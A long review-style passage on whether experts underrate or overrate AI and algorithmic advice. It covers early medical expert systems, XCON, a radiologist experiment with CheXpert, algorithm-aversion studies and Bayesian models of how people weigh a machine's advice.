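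Roughly half of the improvement came from a structured form for recording symptoms, not from the program. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% among doctors who received only the form, and to 64.8% among those who had both the form and the computer. The trial also compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, though the researchers introduced the program in stages at some hospitals to reduce the risk that doctors were improving merely because they were being watched.

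The program itself was right in 68.2% of the cases where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known, or just over 70% if the cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter are included. Its accuracy in the original study was 91.8%. Adams and colleagues point out that the doctors in the new trial were more junior, and the program depended on what the doctors found when they examined the patient. If a surgeon elsewhere had read about the 1971 result and guessed that the program would be right 70% of the time in her own hospital, she would have seemed sceptical, but her estimate would have been about right.

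How often doctors used the program was a poor guide to what they thought of it. The trial encouraged doctors to consult the computer immediately for 7,757 patients. Doctors ran the program themselves for 44% of these patients, and research assistants ran it for another 30%. But when the researchers surveyed 100 users afterwards, 94% of those who responded wanted the system, with some changes, to be more widely available. Four disapproved of it on principle. The most common complaint, made by 30%, was that it was slow to use when they were busy.

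### INTERNIST-1 and its successors

MYCIN and the Leeds program each dealt with a small part of medicine. At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople tried to cover all of internal medicine. Their program, INTERNIST-1, had profiles of more than 500 diseases, which had taken 15 person-years to compile. Each profile recorded how strongly each finding suggests the disease and how often patients with the disease have that finding. A disease gained points for each finding it explained, and lost points for findings it didn't explain and for expected findings that the patient didn't have. The program settled on a diagnosis if its score was at least 90 points higher than any competitor's.

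*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) tested the program on difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. The cases had 43 major diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, the doctors who had treated the patients got 28, and the experts the hospital had invited to discuss the cases got 35. But the program named slightly fewer diseases that the patients didn't have (11, compared with 13 for each group of doctors).

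But the researchers could use only 19 of the 42 cases they looked at, because in the others the patient had a major disease missing from the program. They estimated that INTERNIST-1 covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a difficult case involves three major diagnoses, the chance that the program covers all three is at most 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. A doctor who had tried it on her own hardest patients could, without making any mistake, have rated it much lower than its published score.

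INTERNIST-1 also could not represent time, and users had to describe each patient in a special vocabulary of about 3,550 terms. Miller and colleagues, who built the system, agreed with doctors who didn't want to use it and concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

*Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994) compared four commercial programs, including QMR, which used INTERNIST-1's knowledge base. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases based on real patients, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The programs' share of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses they listed were relevant, and they missed more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had considered reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of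 but agreed were relevant. Doctors could therefore have accurately described the same program's lists as full of noise or as helpful.

### XCON and the expert-system boom

The best-known expert system that a company adopted came from outside medicine. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their computers, so nearly every order was unique, and many lacked an essential part. Conventional programs had failed to solve this problem. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes R1, later called XCON, which McDermott built at Carnegie Mellon University. It added missing parts to an order and worked out where each part should go.

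In April 1979 McDermott demonstrated a prototype to about 60 of DEC's staff, and none of them was convinced that it could ever handle really complex orders. They clearly underestimated what it would become, since it was doing the job within a year. But McDermott underestimated how much work remained. He guessed that the prototype, with 250 rules, had half the knowledge it needed, and by September it had 750.

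DEC then had six experts check the program's work on 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, so at least 76% of the orders had none. According to McDermott, the experts were extremely impressed. All but two of the mistakes concerned details that human configurers didn't work out at all, and the experts thought the program would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses. DEC started using it regularly in January 1980. These experts rated the system highly even after seeing its errors, though they knew they were judging a program's work, and the account comes from McDermott, who built it.

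Keeping XCON accurate was expensive. Polit (1984), in *R1 And Beyond*, recalls that DEC's engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. To staff its expert systems, DEC set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a university teaching page, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy. It puts the savings at $25 million a year but adds that the system needed expensive rewriting.

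XCON's success helped start a boom. From about 1982, newspapers and magazines covered AI widely, Japan made it the focus of a national computing project, and many American companies began developing expert systems. Polit, who worked at DEC, warned against inflated expectations. In 1987 the market for computers designed to run AI programs collapsed, as cheaper general-purpose machines became good enough, and many expert-system companies failed or moved into other work.

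Expert systems also disappointed in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, said that few programs, if any, were actively advising doctors, and that after decades of promises "skepticism at this point is understandable". People who had predicted that expert systems would not soon transform medicine were right, and they had good reasons. The programs covered too little, went out of date and needed specialists to maintain them. But this failure is not evidence that the programs were inaccurate at the narrow tasks researchers had tested them on.

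### What doctors said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that give medical advice (*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, 1981). Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who had not. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for such a program, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

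The doctors' top requirement was that a program be able to explain its decisions (1.42), followed by that it be available at any time and place (1.14). "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" came second to last, at −0.45. The doctors also thought these programs were unlikely to reduce the need for specialists or to be unreliable because of malfunctions. Surgeons were less enthusiastic than other doctors. They accepted an average of 4.4 of eight proposed uses of computers, compared with 6.0 for doctors in medical fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics.

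These answers don't fit the idea that doctors rejected computers out of fear or because they demanded perfection. But the sample was mostly academic or connected to Stanford, and only 41% of the doctors outside the course returned the questionnaire. Doctors in private practice, who would have been most of the potential users, had lower expectations than academics. The survey also asked what programs should do and how they might affect medicine, not how often any particular program was right.

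The doctors' stated demands were also a poor guide to what they would use. MYCIN could explain its reasoning, but it stayed in the laboratory. Its developers had believed that doctors rejected purely statistical programs mainly because the programs gave no explanations, but doctors in eight hospitals used the Leeds program, which was statistical. The surveyed doctors gave "should demand little effort from physician to learn or use" only 0.35, ninth of the 15. Yet effort was the main obstacle that MYCIN's developers foresaw and the main complaint in the Leeds trial.

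### From "unused" to "underrated"

Slow sessions, typing and a poor fit with the working day are practical drawbacks that could deter even an expert who judged a system's accuracy correctly. Liability is another drawback, although the evidence for it here is thin. The doctors in Teach and Shortliffe's survey thought serious legal and ethical problems slightly unlikely, but they expected patients to blame the programs for errors.

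Some of the other reasons do involve accuracy. Doctors who were too satisfied with their own prescribing may have misjudged how MYCIN compared with them, because they would have seen no need for it even if they had known its score. Upkeep is at first a matter of cost, but a program becomes less accurate once nobody pays to maintain it. Narrow scope lowers a program's accuracy over the whole job, so a doctor who complains about it may be judging the program correctly. A demand for explanations is the hardest to classify, since it could come from a low opinion of the program or from a sensible wish to catch its mistakes.

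A little arithmetic shows how weak the inference from disuse is. Suppose it is equally likely that doctors underrate an accurate program and that they rate it correctly. If they underrate it, there is a 95% chance that it goes unused. If they rate it correctly, there is still an 85% chance, because of costs like MYCIN's. Learning that the program went unused should then raise the probability that doctors underrated it from 50% to only

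0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%

These numbers are invented, but the conclusion depends mainly on the 85%. If programs were cheap and convenient enough that only 20% of correctly rated ones went unused, disuse would raise the probability of underrating to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%. Disuse is therefore better evidence of underrating for a tool that answers in seconds than for one that takes half an hour. None of these studies measured how accurate doctors thought a program was.

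Test scores were an equally poor guide to whether people would use a system. MYCIN had the highest rating in its study but no routine users, while DEC adopted XCON after experts had found 12 mistakes in 50 orders. These are a few famous cases rather than a fair sample, but the systems that people used regularly helped with work that already had to be done. XCON relieved a bottleneck in DEC's factories, and ONCOCIN replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in. ONCOCIN's developers also made it more attractive to doctors, without changing the accuracy of its advice, by installing a small printer that produced the notes for each visit so that doctors didn't have to dictate them.

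## How experts weigh a machine's advice against their own view

Hardly anyone asked doctors how accurate they thought expert systems were, so the history of these programs offers little evidence on the question. Experiments on advice give more direct evidence, because they measure how far experts move their answers towards a machine's. Experts who move less than the machine's accuracy warrants show automation neglect, and those who move more show automation bias. It is hard to work out how far an expert should have moved.

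Weight on advice measures how far a person moves from their own estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. It works well for quantities such as a stranger's body weight, where the best combined estimate normally lies between the two guesses, but it can mislead for probabilities. Suppose a patient belongs to a group in which half have a certain disease. A radiologist puts the chance at 60% after examining the scan, and an AI with completely separate evidence puts it at 70%. Both have found evidence for the disease, so together they justify more confidence than either alone. The combined odds should be 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to 1, or 78%. The radiologist should therefore move past the AI's answer, from 60% to 78%, which is a weight of 180%. Logg and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting any weight above 100% as 100%.

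### A model of belief updating

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use a model that avoids this problem because it deals in evidence rather than distance. The strength of a piece of evidence is a ratio: how many times more likely the evidence would be if the patient had the disease than if she did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies these ratios when the pieces of evidence are independent:

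posterior odds = prior odds × own evidence ratio × AI evidence ratio

People don't follow this rule exactly, so the model adds two exponents, an idea that goes back to work by David Grether in 1980:

posterior odds = (prior odds × own evidence ratio)^d × (AI evidence ratio)^b

Here d is the weight the expert gives to what she believed before seeing the AI's answer, and b is the weight she gives to the AI's evidence. A perfect updater has b = d = 1. Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as b < d and automation bias as b > d. If the expert gives her own view its proper weight (d = 1), neglect means an exponent below 1 on the AI's evidence, and bias an exponent above 1.

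Say that one patient in ten has the disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist finds the X-ray mildly reassuring, with a ratio of 0.5, which lowers the odds to 1 to 18, or about 5%. The AI then gives a score that is six times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, the odds become

(1/9) × 0.5 × 6 = 1/3

which is a probability of 25%. If she gives the AI an exponent of only 0.4, she multiplies by 6^0.4 = 2.05 instead of 6 and ends at about 10%.

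She may be right to discount the AI's score this heavily, though, because she and the AI looked at the same X-ray. If the score partly reflects a shadow that she has already taken into account, using the full ratio of 6 would count the shadow twice. Suppose that, given what she already knows, the AI's score warrants a ratio of only 2. The correct odds are then (1/9) × 0.5 × 2 = 1/9, or 10%, and her discount is right. If the ratio is only 1.2, the correct answer is 6%, and her 10% gives the AI too much weight. The same response to the same advice can therefore be neglect, good judgment or bias, depending on how much the two sources overlap. To tell these apart, researchers need the same experts' judgments of the same cases with and without the AI, plus a reference standard.

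### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues collected such data from 227 professional radiologists, about 60% of whom had worked with AI tools before. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

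Radiologists always saw the X-ray. The experiment used a two-by-two design to vary whether they also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 program trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image, so radiologists who saw the clinical history had information that the AI lacked.

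The researchers ran this design in three ways. One group of 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. From the repeated readings, the researchers could see how each radiologist's view of each patient changed.

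The radiologists had good information about the AI. Before the radiologists started, the researchers explained how it was built and how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research, and showed them its output for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% said it was inaccurate and 13% said it was unlikely to help in practice.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its accuracy, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the abnormality gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.85. The best mathematical combination of a radiologist's probabilities and the AI's did better than the AI alone, reaching 0.88, which would beat 86% of the radiologists.

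Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. But on average they became no more accurate, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to these effects.

The AI's help had no average effect because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality and got worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also improved on cases they had been unsure about and got worse on those where they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

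### Why better information made some readings worse

Automation neglect can't explain the losses by itself. If a radiologist gives her own view its full weight and her only mistake is to underweight the AI's advice, she adjusts her view in the right direction but not far enough. Whenever this adjustment changes her decision, a full update would have changed it too, so the AI can only help her.

In the model that fitted the data best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. With those exponents, the radiologist in the example above would end at 11%. In that model, the radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as if it were independent of their own, although the two overlap. Agarwal and colleagues call this error signal dependence neglect. A radiologist who already finds an X-ray suspicious should expect the AI to give a high score if the disease is present. A middling score of 35% should therefore lower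 her estimate, even though far fewer than 35% of patients have the disease. The radiologists tended to raise their estimates when they saw scores like this, whereas correct updating would have lowered them on average.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist ignored the overlap, then checked how the AI had actually affected her error. They measured error as the gap between her probability and the reference standard, which was either 0 or 1. The average error across the experiment was 0.22.

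| A radiologist who ignored the overlap would move | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| The right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost exactly cancel:

0.251 × (−0.095) + 0.524 × 0.032 + 0.225 × 0.042 = 0.002

The exponent of 0.26 overstates the neglect because it applies to the AI's whole evidence ratio, including the part that overlaps with the radiologists' own reading, which they were right to discount. Two alternative models count only what the AI adds to that reading. They fit the data less well, but they also put b (0.25 and 0.53) far below d (close to 1). Overlap therefore probably justifies only part of the discount.

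These mistakes limit the value of showing radiologists the AI's advice. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its answer, but radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, under the best division of cases, most should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its answer. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists who see the AI's answer.

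It is less clear that the radiologists underrated the AI. They gave it little weight, but few of them called it inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether the radiologists misunderstood the AI or combined good information badly. They also never presented the same probabilities as a colleague's opinion, so the radiologists could have been reluctant to take advice from anyone. CheXpert only classifies images, and the researchers leave open whether experts would treat generative AI, which can explain and discuss its answer, the same way.

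### Accuracy according to whom?

All of these results depend on a reference standard made from expert opinion. Five specialists in chest radiology at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York gave probabilities for every patient, and the researchers counted an abnormality as present if the average was above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues had good reason to use a panel, because many chest abnormalities have no definitive test and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill. But this makes "accurate" mean only "in agreement with the panel". If the AI detected something real that most of the specialists missed, that would count as a mistake. The specialists could also read the clinical history, which the AI could not.

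The AI's rank among the radiologists depends heavily on the standard used to judge accuracy. It beats 78% of them by the main standard, but only 43 to 48% if the correct answer is the average opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment. If only cases with a clear verdict from the Mount Sinai panel count, it beats 61%. Its rank also varies by condition, from the 89th percentile for partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) to the 42nd for fluid in the lungs (edema). A radiologist who considered the AI about as good as a typical colleague would have underrated it by the main standard, but been roughly right by the average-opinion standard.

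The main pattern holds under the alternative standards, with no average benefit from the AI and losses when it was uncertain. But the weight the AI deserved depends on its accuracy, so the small standard error on b (0.02) understates the uncertainty about the size of the neglect.

### When professionals give a machine too much weight

The experiment also produced some evidence that radiologists relied too much on the AI. When they had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong, they became less accurate after seeing the AI's probabilities. Although the same radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, someone who studied only these readings might diagnose automation bias. If a hospital responded by telling them to trust the AI less, they would do better in these cases but benefit less when the AI was confident and right.

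Agarwal and colleagues also estimated b and d separately for each radiologist. The tendency towards neglect or bias varied from person to person, although the estimates centred close to the overall figures. Some professionals may therefore follow a machine too readily even though the average exponent is 0.26. About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI.

Automation bias, which corresponds to an exponent above 1, can leave an expert worse off than having no AI, while pure neglect only wastes some of the AI's benefit. Suppose the radiologist whose own odds are 1 to 18 orders a follow-up scan whenever the probability exceeds 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An AI likelihood ratio of 3 from independent evidence should bring her odds to 3 to 18, a probability of 14%, which is too low for a scan. With an exponent of 1.5, she instead multiplies her odds by 3^1.5 = 5.2 and reaches 22%,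 so she orders a scan that the evidence doesn't justify. Any exponent from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 would have led her to the right decision.

### Do experts discount advice more than laypeople?

Radiologists' neglect of an AI would be weaker evidence about experts if everyone else neglected machines just as much. Logg and colleagues gave ordinary people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a stranger was from a photograph. They gave the advice 45% weight if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The result was similar for predictions of a song's place in the charts (37% against 21%) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues call this preference "algorithm appreciation".

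Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the attraction experiment to 119 researchers who study judgment and offered them a bonus for predicting the results accurately. On average, the researchers expected participants to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice. Participants actually gave human advice about 11 points less weight.

But laypeople can give an algorithm more weight than they give a person and still give it far less than it deserves. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 people. If everyone's guess is equally good, a participant's own guess deserves 1/315 of the weight, and the algorithm's estimate deserves more than 99%. Participants gave it 34%. Others received the guess of one randomly chosen person, which deserved about 50%, and gave it 24%, a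 much smaller shortfall.

Logg and colleagues then compared 301 laypeople with the 70 national security professionals. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts, about electric car sales, sanctions in response to a cyberattack, and the date on which Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union. The laypeople relied more on advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than on advice labeled as coming from other people. The professionals relied little on either and did not favor the algorithm. The laypeople's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's, and about equally accurate when it was labeled as other people's.

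This is the most direct comparison of experts and laypeople here, but it has several weaknesses. The professionals had no special knowledge of strangers' weights or car sales, and the main analysis pools all four tasks, so the result doesn't show that they resisted advice because they knew the subject. Some of the advice was poor. It put the chance of the sanctions at 12%, and the United States imposed them two days before the deadline, so ignoring that advice turned out well. The professionals were volunteers from email lists, 67 of the 70 were men, and they may have differed from the online sample in many other ways. People who barely change their estimates for any adviser also have little room to show a preference between advisers.

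Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating a verdict. Together with the national security results, this suggests that experts are less willing than novices to take advice in general. It is much weaker evidence that they have a particular prejudice against machines.

### Overrating oneself

An expert may also give a machine's advice too little influence because she overrates her own judgment. Suppose the radiologist whose reading of the X-ray deserves a ratio of 0.5 treats it as much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.2. If she then gives the AI its full weight, her odds are (1/9) × 0.2 × 6 = 0.13, or about 12%. This is close to the 10% she would reach by reading the X-ray correctly and giving the AI an exponent of 0.4. To tell the two errors apart, we need her estimate from before she saw the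 AI's advice, which would be about 2% if she overrates her own reading and 5% if she underrates the AI.

Logg and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment with 403 people, who had to choose which estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Participants were equally confident in the algorithm in both situations. Fewer chose it over their own estimate because they were more confident in themselves than in a stranger.

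The evidence on radiologists is consistent with this. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI, while neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. If that holds up, teaching experts how often they are right may help more than teaching them about the machine. But more confident people do not always discount advice more. In the photograph experiment, people who were more confident in their first guess gave the advice no less weight than others.

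### Aversion and appreciation across hundreds of experiments

Three meta-analyses from 2025 combine a much larger body of research on whether people prefer AI or humans. They express the preference as Cohen's d, which is the average response to AI minus the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation. A negative d means people prefer humans, which researchers call AI aversion or algorithm aversion.

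Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from about 119,000 people and found a small average effect of −0.15. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 46% of the time. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found an effect of −0.21 across 440 results from studies of consumers.

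The averages combine very different situations. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separated 442 results by two features of the task. People preferred AI (0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment, as in MIT Sloan's examples of predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting. They preferred humans (−0.50) in all other situations, including tasks where AI seemed more capable but people wanted personal attention. Aversion therefore doesn't necessarily mean a low opinion of the AI's accuracy.

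Li and colleagues also found that, after allowing for differences between studies, acceptance was 0.48 higher when the AI seemed more capable than humans and 0.36 higher when participants could earn a reward for doing well. It was 0.34 lower when the AI would carry out a task instead of giving advice, and about 0.2 lower when the task involved moral judgment or sensitive personal data. High stakes may also matter. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most involving serious risks, and a strong majority preferred a human to decide.

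Aversion has also declined over time. Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance rose by 0.02 a year. Zehnle and colleagues report that aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent studies, particularly when people judged AI's performance or competence. They also report that it was weaker in more realistic studies. Since aversion has faded as AI has improved, it may partly have been a reasonable response to what earlier systems could do.

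But these meta-analyses can't show whether experts are more averse than laypeople. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between professional and consumer uses of AI, but that comparison concerned the setting of the task, such as a courtroom, rather than the participants' skill. Qin and colleagues tested study features including gender, publication year and national unemployment, but not expertise. Most of the outcomes in the meta-analyses are also preferences rather than estimates of accuracy. And although Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that watching an algorithm make a mistake can put people off it, participants in many experiments, including most of those by Logg and colleagues, had not seen the algorithm make one.

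Research on investment professionals suggests that the weight experts give a machine's advice depends on what it recommends. In the experiments reported in *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, AI advice against an investment significantly changed experts' evaluations, but advice in favour of one did not. The experts showed no such asymmetry when the advice came from a person. They thought that AI could use explicit knowledge, such as figures and stated criteria, but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and can't easily write down. They reasoned that explicit knowledge alone might be enough to reject a company, but that backing one required both.

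In the updating model, these experts had a higher exponent for the AI's warnings than for its endorsements. That is a mistake only if the endorsements were more reliable than the experts assumed. Researchers would have concluded that the experts took AI seriously if they had tested only warnings, and that the experts ignored it if they had tested only endorsements.

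## Why one obvious mistake can outweigh a good record

An expert judging an AI system in her own field has often seen it make mistakes, unlike many participants in the experiments on advice. One bad answer may affect her opinion more than dozens of good ones. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suggest that people forgive themselves for choosing a slow route to work but lose confidence in a GPS that makes the same mistake. They tested this idea in five studies where people bet on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's.

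### Betting on a model after seeing it err

In the first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer. They saw the applications of real MBA students, including test scores, work experience and interview ratings, and predicted how each student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first practised on 15 students and saw how far off their own predictions were. Others saw only the model's predictions and the true results, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten new students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

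People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it, although their own average error was about 20% larger than the model's. In another study, 354 people chose between betting on the model and betting on an earlier participant, rather than on themselves. Seeing the model's results also made them less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation. But self-confidence did matter. When Dietvorst and colleagues made the target easier by paying people for any prediction within 20 percentiles, people became more confident in themselves and bet on the model less, though they thought no worse of it.

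Two more studies used the task of ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers, which the model did far better than people. The results below are from the larger study, which had 1,036 participants. The shares come from *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the published data.

| What participants saw in practice | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model (1–5) | Confidence in themselves (1–5) |
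|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own results | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's results | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Overall, 57% of the people who had not seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. People's own errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing their own errors made no significant difference to how they bet. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both their own results and the model's saw the model do better. Even these participants were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen its results, and this difference was significant in three of the four studies that could test it.

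Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their studies, the humans' mistakes were larger, which makes the result more striking. But people also expected more of the model from the start. In the large airline study, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves 17. Among people who had seen both the model's results and their own, the estimates were 16 and 9. Both estimates were lower by about half, so on this measure people lost as much faith in themselves as in the model.

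It may also be reasonable to forgive a person more readily than a model. Participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That is often true, but it didn't matter for these bets because nobody got feedback during the paid round.

### Did people underrate the model?

People who abandoned the model sometimes still overestimated it. It ranked 6 states exactly right, so those who expected 16 were far too optimistic. People also overestimated the model in the MBA study. The model's average winnings imply that about 18% of its predictions were within 5 percentiles of the truth, but people with no practice guessed 47%, and those who had seen only its results guessed 28%. Seeing the model err therefore made their estimates of its performance more accurate.

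In the large airline study, people who saw both the model's results and their own underestimated how much better the model was. They thought it was off by an average of 6.5 ranks, when the true figure was 4.3. They were almost exactly right about their own average error, at 8.3 ranks. They therefore thought the model was better than they were by less than 2 ranks, when its real advantage was 4.

Even so, they thought the model was better, yet only 42% of them bet on it. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. So people avoided the model partly because they misjudged how it compared with the human, and partly out of a reluctance that their estimates of accuracy don't explain. The bet was also all or nothing, and people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts.

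### How well the finding holds up

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large airline study as a replication of the smaller one, because some of their earlier, similar studies had produced weaker results. The effect replicated, but it was much smaller than in the first MBA study. Kluver, in a review also called *Algorithm Aversion*, estimates from the published chart that 60 to 70% of people bet on the model before seeing its results and 20 to 40% afterwards. The corresponding figures in the large study were 57% and 43%.

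*Reproducing the original findings* got the same figures for that study as the original. This rules out a calculation error, but it doesn't show that new participants would behave the same way. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) complains that experimental psychology before the mid-2010s was full of small samples, barely significant results and data that nobody else could check. *Algorithm Aversion* comes from the end of that period, but its data are public and its largest study had many participants.

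A recent experiment with generative AI also found that errors put people off, but not by much. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

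We can compare these bids with the tool's apparent value. A chance to win 50 cents with the tool is worth 45 cents if it succeeds 90% of the time and 25 cents if it succeeds half the time. The extra failures should have lowered the bids by about 20 cents, but they lowered them by only about 6. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their ability to write good ones. But it suggests that they underreacted to additional errors, even though they bid too little for the tool that had failed only once.

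### Human projection

People may judge a system more by which errors it makes than by how many. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add fractions, so a person who can't add fractions is probably bad at mathematics. The same inference can be wrong for an AI, because tasks that are easy for people aren't always easy for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for the assumption that the same tasks are easy for both.

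Suppose a system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and we then see it make an elementary error. Among people, say, such an error is 20 times as likely to come from a weak performer as from a strong one. If the same is true of the system, the probability that it is strong falls from 50% to

1 / (1 + 20) = 5%

But if strong AI systems also make elementary errors fairly often, the error might be only 4 times as likely to come from a weak one. The probability then falls to

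1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

Someone who uses the human ratio for the AI would think it four times less likely to be strong than it really is.

One mistake can outweigh a good record by the same arithmetic. Suppose a system gives ten good answers to ordinary questions. Weak systems usually get these right too, so each good answer is only 1.2 times as likely to come from a strong system as from a weak one. Together, the ten answers raise the odds that the system is strong to 1.2^10 = 6.2 to 1, a probability of 86%. One elementary error then lowers that probability to 24% with the human ratio of 20, but only to 61% with a ratio of 4.

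In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, people judge how hard a task is for an AI by mixing two things:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

Here λ (lambda) is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If 70% of people fail a problem and the AI fails it 20% of the time, someone with a λ of 0.5 will expect the AI to fail it 45% of the time.

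Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with their 414 school mathematics problems. They asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, the version available in August 2023) had solved particular problems, and another 222 to do the same for a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, the estimates were about 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. The estimates for ChatGPT should have barely changed, because its failures had no significant relationship to how hard people found the problems.

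GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the experiment measured people's beliefs, and people could make the same mistake about any system whose errors don't match what people find difficult. On average, participants estimated ChatGPT's score at 80%, close to its true score of 82%. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. If experts also expect AI to struggle where people do, they will underrate it mainly on hard problems, which may be the ones they care about most.

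### How people react to easy mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also showed people a single success or failure by ChatGPT and asked them to revise their estimate of how it would do on another, very hard problem. People lowered their estimate more if ChatGPT had failed an easy problem than if it had failed a hard one. The regression implies a difference of about 5 percentage points.

Their field experiment used a different AI, the parenting chatbot Dewey. It matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

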